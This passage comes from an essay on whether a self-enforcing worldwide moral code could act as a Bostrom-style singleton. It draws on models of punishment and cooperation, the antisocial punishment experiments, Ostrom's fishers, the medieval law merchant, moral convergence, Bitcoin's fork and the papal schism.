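In earlier models, reciprocity alone was unlikely to sustain cooperation in groups of more than about ten, so larger groups have to rely heavily on punishment. Henrich and Boyd (2001) suggest that the regress can stop because each further level of punishment is needed less often than the one before. Suppose, with invented figures, that one person in a hundred breaks a rule in a given year and that a neighbour loses 2 units by punishing him. The neighbour's expected loss is 0.02 units a year. If one neighbour in a hundred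 fails to punish, the expected loss from punishing those neighbours is about 0.0002 units a year, and at the next level it is about 0.000002. Eventually the loss is so small that a slight tendency to copy what most people do outweighs it.

Competition between groups might also keep people willing to punish. In *The evolution of altruistic punishment* (Boyd, Gintis and colleagues, 2003), punishers are at little disadvantage within their group once cheats are rare, because they seldom have to punish anyone. Groups with many punishers cooperate better and tend to replace groups with few. This process may help explain how humans came to punish strangers, but the competition would end under a worldwide code because there would be no other groups.

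Scientific American's *Punishing Cheaters Promotes the Evolution of Cooperation* describes a later model by three of the same researchers, in which people punish only if enough others will join them, so each punisher bears less of the burden. This could work against a dangerous offender whom nobody would dare to confront alone. But the punishers would first have to agree that he had broken the code, as citizens in Weingast's model must agree that their ruler has broken the constitution.

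### Codes that help nobody

A moral code can be stable without being good. Boyd and Richerson's *Punishment allows the evolution of cooperation (or anything else) in sizable groups* (1992) analyses a mathematical model in which people interact repeatedly in groups and can punish one another after each round. "Moralistic" people in the model cooperate, and punish anyone who fails to cooperate or to punish. If being punished is harmful enough, a population of such people is stable, because anyone who behaves differently does worse. The same reasoning applies to any behaviour that would otherwise be bad for the individual, whether or not it benefits the group.

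Suppose a group of twenty has a rule that everyone must wear an iron hat, which causes the wearer 5 units of discomfort a day and benefits nobody. Each of the other nineteen fines a bareheaded person 1 unit a day, and they also fine anyone who refuses to impose the fine. Someone who takes off his hat saves 5 units and loses 19 in fines. All twenty would be happier without the rule, but at least fourteen of the nineteen must stop fining people before anyone can go bareheaded without a net loss.

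Chinese families bound their daughters' feet for about a thousand years, partly because they feared that no one would marry a woman with natural feet. From the 1890s, reformers founded associations whose members pledged not to bind their daughters' feet and not to let their sons marry women with bound feet. These pledges led many families to change at the same time, and the practice largely disappeared within a few decades. The reformers could also point out that women in other countries did not bind their feet. Reformers under a worldwide moral code would have no foreign example to cite, and the code's followers might punish them for suggesting a change.

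Followers could not escape a self-enforcing code by moving away either, so the case for it depends on whether they chose good rules or whether the rules include a safe way to propose better ones.

### What people do when they can punish

Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter (2008), in *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies*, tested how people in different places use the power to punish. They recruited 1,120 students in sixteen cities, including Boston, Chengdu, Istanbul and Muscat. The students played in groups of four for ten rounds, for real money. In each round a player received 20 tokens and decided how many to put into a group project. Every token in the project paid 0.4 tokens to each of the four players. If they all contributed everything, each ended the round with 32 tokens, but a player always earned more by keeping his tokens.

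The students played one version of the game without punishment. In the other, they saw what each member had contributed and could then pay to punish one another. Each token spent took three from the person punished, and a player could spend up to ten tokens on each person in a round. Players never learned who had punished them.

Average contributions across the cities ranged from 29 to 90 per cent of the tokens with punishment, and from about 25 to 58 per cent without it. According to *Anti-social Punishment*, a forum post about the experiment, the power to punish made little difference to contributions in Athens, Dnipropetrovsk, Istanbul, Minsk, Muscat, Riyadh and Samara.

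Players in some of these cities punished people who had contributed as much as they had, or more, almost as harshly as people who had contributed less. Herrmann and colleagues call this antisocial punishment, and players cooperated less in cities that had more of it. Revenge seems to explain part of it. Players who lost tokens to punishment in one round spent more on punishing generous members in the next, perhaps because they guessed that those members had punished them.

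In the threshold model, antisocial punishment has the same effect as a high rate of wrongful exclusion. If followers are punished as often as everyone else, *d* − *e* is zero, and no one benefits from joining, however many others have joined. A world code therefore needs people to accept punishment they deserve, as well as people willing to punish.

Antisocial punishment was more common in countries with weak norms of civic cooperation and a weak rule of law. The economist Herbert Gintis linked low levels of it to democracy, but National Geographic's *Punishing slackers and do-gooders* points to China as an exception, with few political freedoms but little antisocial punishment. Data from sixteen groups of students cannot show whether good courts make people punish fairly or fair-minded people build good courts. But if the first explanation is right, an informal code would work best where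 courts backed it, and a diffuse code is supposed to work without them.

### Judges and records

Some communities enforce their own rules. Assadi describes the fishers of Alanya, in Turkey, whom the political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied. In the 1970s they limited the number of licences and divided the water into numbered places, far enough apart that boats did not interfere with one another. They drew lots for starting places, and each boat then moved along one place every day, under a system that no outside power had to police.

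The fishing arrangement made cheating easy to notice. A fisher who took someone else's spot harmed a particular person, who was likely to arrive and find him there. A secret weapons laboratory, by contrast, would harm nobody until it succeeded, and its neighbours might not know what was inside.

Merchants in medieval Europe had a harder problem than the fishers, because they often traded with strangers they might never see again. They relied partly on the law merchant, a body of commercial custom that private judges applied at trading fairs. In 1990 Paul Milgrom, Douglass North and Barry Weingast published a model of how such judges could keep traders honest without police.

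Before making a deal, a trader can pay the judge to tell him whether the other party has refused to pay damages in an earlier case. If he doesn't ask, he cannot sue if the deal goes wrong. If he does ask and the other party cheats him, the judge can award damages. The judge has no way to collect the money, but he records any refusal to pay, and nobody who asks about the debtor will trade with him until he pays.

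Suppose that an honest deal earns a trader 10 coins at each fair, checking costs 1, cheating brings in an extra 8, and the damages are 12. Cheating leaves the trader 4 coins worse off if he has to pay the damages. If he refuses to pay, he saves 12 coins but loses 9 at every later fair. A trader who values a coin at the next fair at 90 per cent of a coin today loses the equivalent of 81 coins by refusing, so he pays. One who values it at half a coin loses the equivalent of 9, so he keeps the 12 and never returns. A trader at his last fair also keeps the 12, because he has no later deals to lose.

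A person who expects to conquer the world, like a trader at his last fair, has no reason to avoid a bad record because he won't need anyone's trust afterwards. The law merchant can support ordinary cooperation, but force is still needed against anyone trying to overthrow the code.

The design also gives people a reason to enforce the rules. No one has to punish a careless trader who deals with a known cheat, because he has already given up his right to sue. But this depends on a shared record and a judge whom everyone consults, and both could become centres of power. A judge might threaten to invent a debt unless a trader bribed him. At a fair, a judge who did this might lose his fees as traders took their business elsewhere, but traders would have nowhere else to go if the whole world used a single record.

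Many computers could each hold a copy of the record, so that no single office controlled it. This would make old entries hard to alter, but somebody would still have to decide whether each new entry was true. If an entry claimed that a merchant had sold rotten wool, for example, somebody would have to inspect the wool.

Historians dispute whether private judges were as important as the model suggests. Jeremy Edwards and Sheilagh Ogilvie argued in 2012 that the counts who ruled Champagne and their officials provided courts and enforced contracts at the region's fairs, the most famous in Europe. If so, the best-known example of a private commercial code depended on a government.

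### Agreement without enforcement

If people's values converged, there would be much less need for judges and punishment. Assadi considers why this might happen, using the example of a socialist and a conservative who each want to distribute political literature. They could save money by sharing the work, but neither wants to spread the other's ideas. Two socialists could share the work without this problem.

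A socialist and a conservative may want similar things and disagree mainly about how to get them, for example about whether a higher minimum wage would help the poor. If so, better social science might lead them to agree. If they would still disagree after settling every question of fact, the case for convergence needs one of two further arguments.

The realist argument assumes that moral facts exist independently of what anyone thinks, and that people can discover them by reasoning. Assadi compares ethics to physics. People in the distant future will probably understand physics very well, and if ethics is similar, they may understand it too and agree about what is good.

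The comparison is weak in one respect. An engineer with a false theory of magnets will build motors that don't run, so the mistake is obvious. A society with a false moral theory may still be rich and powerful, as many slave-owning societies were. Even if everyone discovered the moral truth, some people might not act on it, just as a thief can sincerely believe that theft is wrong. Convergence produces a singleton only if people adopt the goals they recognise as right.

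The subjectivist argument doesn't rely on moral facts. On this view, people might reach the same values if each person improved their own, perhaps by learning all the relevant facts, removing contradictions and imagining other people's lives in detail. Assadi thinks agreement is less likely in this case than if moral realism is true. There may be many ways to idealise a person's values, none of them uniquely correct, and they may give different answers. Two people using the same method could also reach different conclusions because they started with different values.

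People would also have to actually carry out this process. Someone who would give up his national loyalties after ten years of reflection may not want to begin, especially if he can see where it would lead.

The kind of goal people share also matters. Kant retold a joke in which Francis I of France says that he and the Emperor Charles V want exactly the same thing, namely Milan. If everyone came to care most about the survival of their own family, they would share a principle but might still fight over food. Convergence would produce harmony only if people wanted the same state of the world, no matter who they were.

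Even then, Assadi notes, people can fail to share information or organise joint work. Suppose an asteroid is approaching and there are two good plans to deflect it, each needing 60 per cent of the world's rockets. If half the owners choose one plan and half the other, both plans fail, although everybody wants to stop the asteroid. People with identical values still need some way to choose between plans.

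### Hanson's world elite

According to Assadi, Robin Hanson has argued that national elites are merging into one coordinated world elite, which might in time become a kind of world government. Officials and experts in different countries read the same research, attend the same conferences and want one another's respect. On this account, a health minister who approved something her foreign colleagues considered disgraceful would lose their respect, even if voters at home did not mind. Assadi gives the example of human cloning, which very different countries regulate in similar ways.

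If Hanson is right, something like the threshold model may already be working, with prestige as the benefit. But similar laws are weak evidence of this, because countries may ban cloning if each government independently thinks it dangerous, or if copying a neighbour's law is easy. Stronger evidence would be a country that obeyed the common rule even though it had much to gain by breaking it.

In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited when they were embryos. Scientists around the world condemned him, including many in China, so the norm was widely shared. But they condemned him after the twins were born, and a Chinese court sent him to prison for three years. Disapproval from the world's elite has had even less effect on North Korea, which has carried out six nuclear tests despite sanctions and near-universal condemnation.

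A world elite could still make a singleton easier to create. If its members ran most governments and already agreed on the main rules, they might need only a modest treaty to turn those rules into law. The treaty would need a way to deal with governments that do not care what the elite thinks, and the order would then be an alliance or a world government.

### Whether a code can be an agency

A set of rules is not obviously a decision-making agency, but Bostrom says that a code qualifies if it leads to "effectively coordinated goal-oriented behavior at the level of world society". That excludes many widespread conventions. English speakers coordinate their use of words well, for example, but the language has no goal, and nothing happens to protect it if people start speaking Spanish.

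The internet comes somewhat closer. Assadi mentions the border gateway protocol, a set of rules that networks use to share routes for data. It coordinates a huge number of computers, although no central authority can force them to take part. But networks have often accepted false announcements. In 2008 a Pakistani company that was trying to block YouTube within Pakistan accidentally announced itself as the best route to the site, and much of the world lost access for about two hours. The protocol could not detect or correct the error, so engineers at other companies had to.

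To count as an agency, a moral code must lead its followers to respond together to threats its founders did not foresee. Suppose the code forbids weapons of mass destruction, and someone builds a machine that can prevent hurricanes but could also cause them. Some followers consider the machine a weapon and refuse to deal with its owner. Others consider it a public service and think that refusing to deal with a loyal follower violates the code. Both groups are trying to follow the code, and each can find support in it.

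The rules that normally protect the code would then make the dispute worse. Followers must punish anyone who ignores a violation, so each side would feel obliged to punish the other for failing to enforce the code properly, and both would attack people who stayed neutral.

In the threshold model, if people split into two equal halves that treat each other as outsiders, each person's gain falls from 7 units to 3.5. If people still meet at random, a small majority for one side would probably end the dispute, because everyone gains by joining the larger group. But if each side does 90 per cent of its business with its own members, a person on either side receives 6.3 units by staying and 0.7 by switching. The split is then stable, and the world has two highest authorities instead of one.

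Even very precise rules can lead to such a split. The digital currency Bitcoin has no central bank. The computers that maintain its shared record accept only entries that follow the rules, so each participant has a reason to follow the rules that the others use. In 2017 participants disagreed about how much data the record should accept at a time. One group changed the limit, and the record split into two, each with its own currency. Everyone involved could read the old rules, and a computer could apply them exactly, but participants still disagreed about whether to change them.

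A religious court or a respected scholar could decide such questions. But if all followers had to accept the decision, the interpreter would be the highest authority, and the order would resemble a dictatorship or government by judges. Having two interpreters is worse. From 1378, rival popes in Rome and Avignon each claimed to lead the Catholic Church, and Europe's rulers chose sides according to their own interests. In 1409, an attempt to replace both resulted in a third pope. The Church reunited only after a council backed by the most powerful rulers settled the dispute in 1417.

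Jewish law shows that a code can last without a central interpreter. It has had no supreme court for about 1,600 years, and for much of that time communities enforced it themselves, in serious cases by refusing to deal with an offender. Rabbis in different countries answered new questions by letter and cited one another's answers, but they often disagreed. Around the year 1000, a ban on having more than one wife spread among the Jews of Germany and France, but many communities in the Islamic world did not adopt it. The law survived partly because the communities could tolerate such differences. A singleton could also tolerate differences over marriage, but not over whether a particular machine was a weapon.

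The followers could instead agree in advance on a procedure for disputed cases, such as a worldwide vote or a panel drawn by lot. They could then reach a single decision without a permanent office, so the code could be an agency in Bostrom's broad sense. Without such a procedure, the code may keep order for a long time, but it stops being a singleton once its followers seriously disagree about what it means.

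### A world of inspectors

The code could be very narrow on paper. It might contain only the prohibitions on weapons, rivals and unauthorised departures, and a duty to shun or stop anyone who breaks them. But that duty would affect every part of people's lives, since it would limit whom they could hire, marry or sell food to. John Stuart Mill warned in *On Liberty* (1859) that social pressure can be more oppressive than many governments because it "leaves fewer means of escape".

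A self-enforcing moral code would also need a great deal of monitoring. In the threshold model, even a code that everyone follows fails if the chance of detecting a non-follower drops below 30 per cent. If each of eight billion people checked on a hundred others a year and spent ten minutes on each, the total would be about 133 billion hours, the work of 67 million full-time inspectors. Because unpaid private citizens would do this work, the order might look minimal to anyone who judged it by the size of its government.

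Better technology could reduce the effort of enforcing the code. David Brin's *The Transparent Society* (1998), which Bostrom cites, describes two cities with cameras on every street. In one, only the police can see the pictures, while in the other anybody can look through any camera, including those in police stations. The second city would suit a self-enforcing code, because its citizens could check one another and no official could hide a violation. But neighbours would also see far more of one another's lives than the code required, and they might eventually start to punish things it did not forbid.

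The code has no army, so its reserve power is whatever its followers can and will do together. Without weapons, they may be unable to stop an armed group, but if some of them keep weapons, those are the people most likely to overthrow the code. Spreading the weapons among thousands of towns would prevent a small group from seizing power, but the towns would need time to agree that there was a threat and to act. That delay might not matter if the threat were a slowly growing army, but it would if the threat were an engineered virus.

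Distance would weaken the code further. Colonists around another star would lose little if people on Earth stopped doing them favours, because the two groups could hardly trade anyway. The colonists might keep the code among themselves, but their version would probably drift away from Earth's over many generations. Followers of the code could refuse to sell rockets to anyone who planned to leave without permission, but this would work only until somebody could build one alone.
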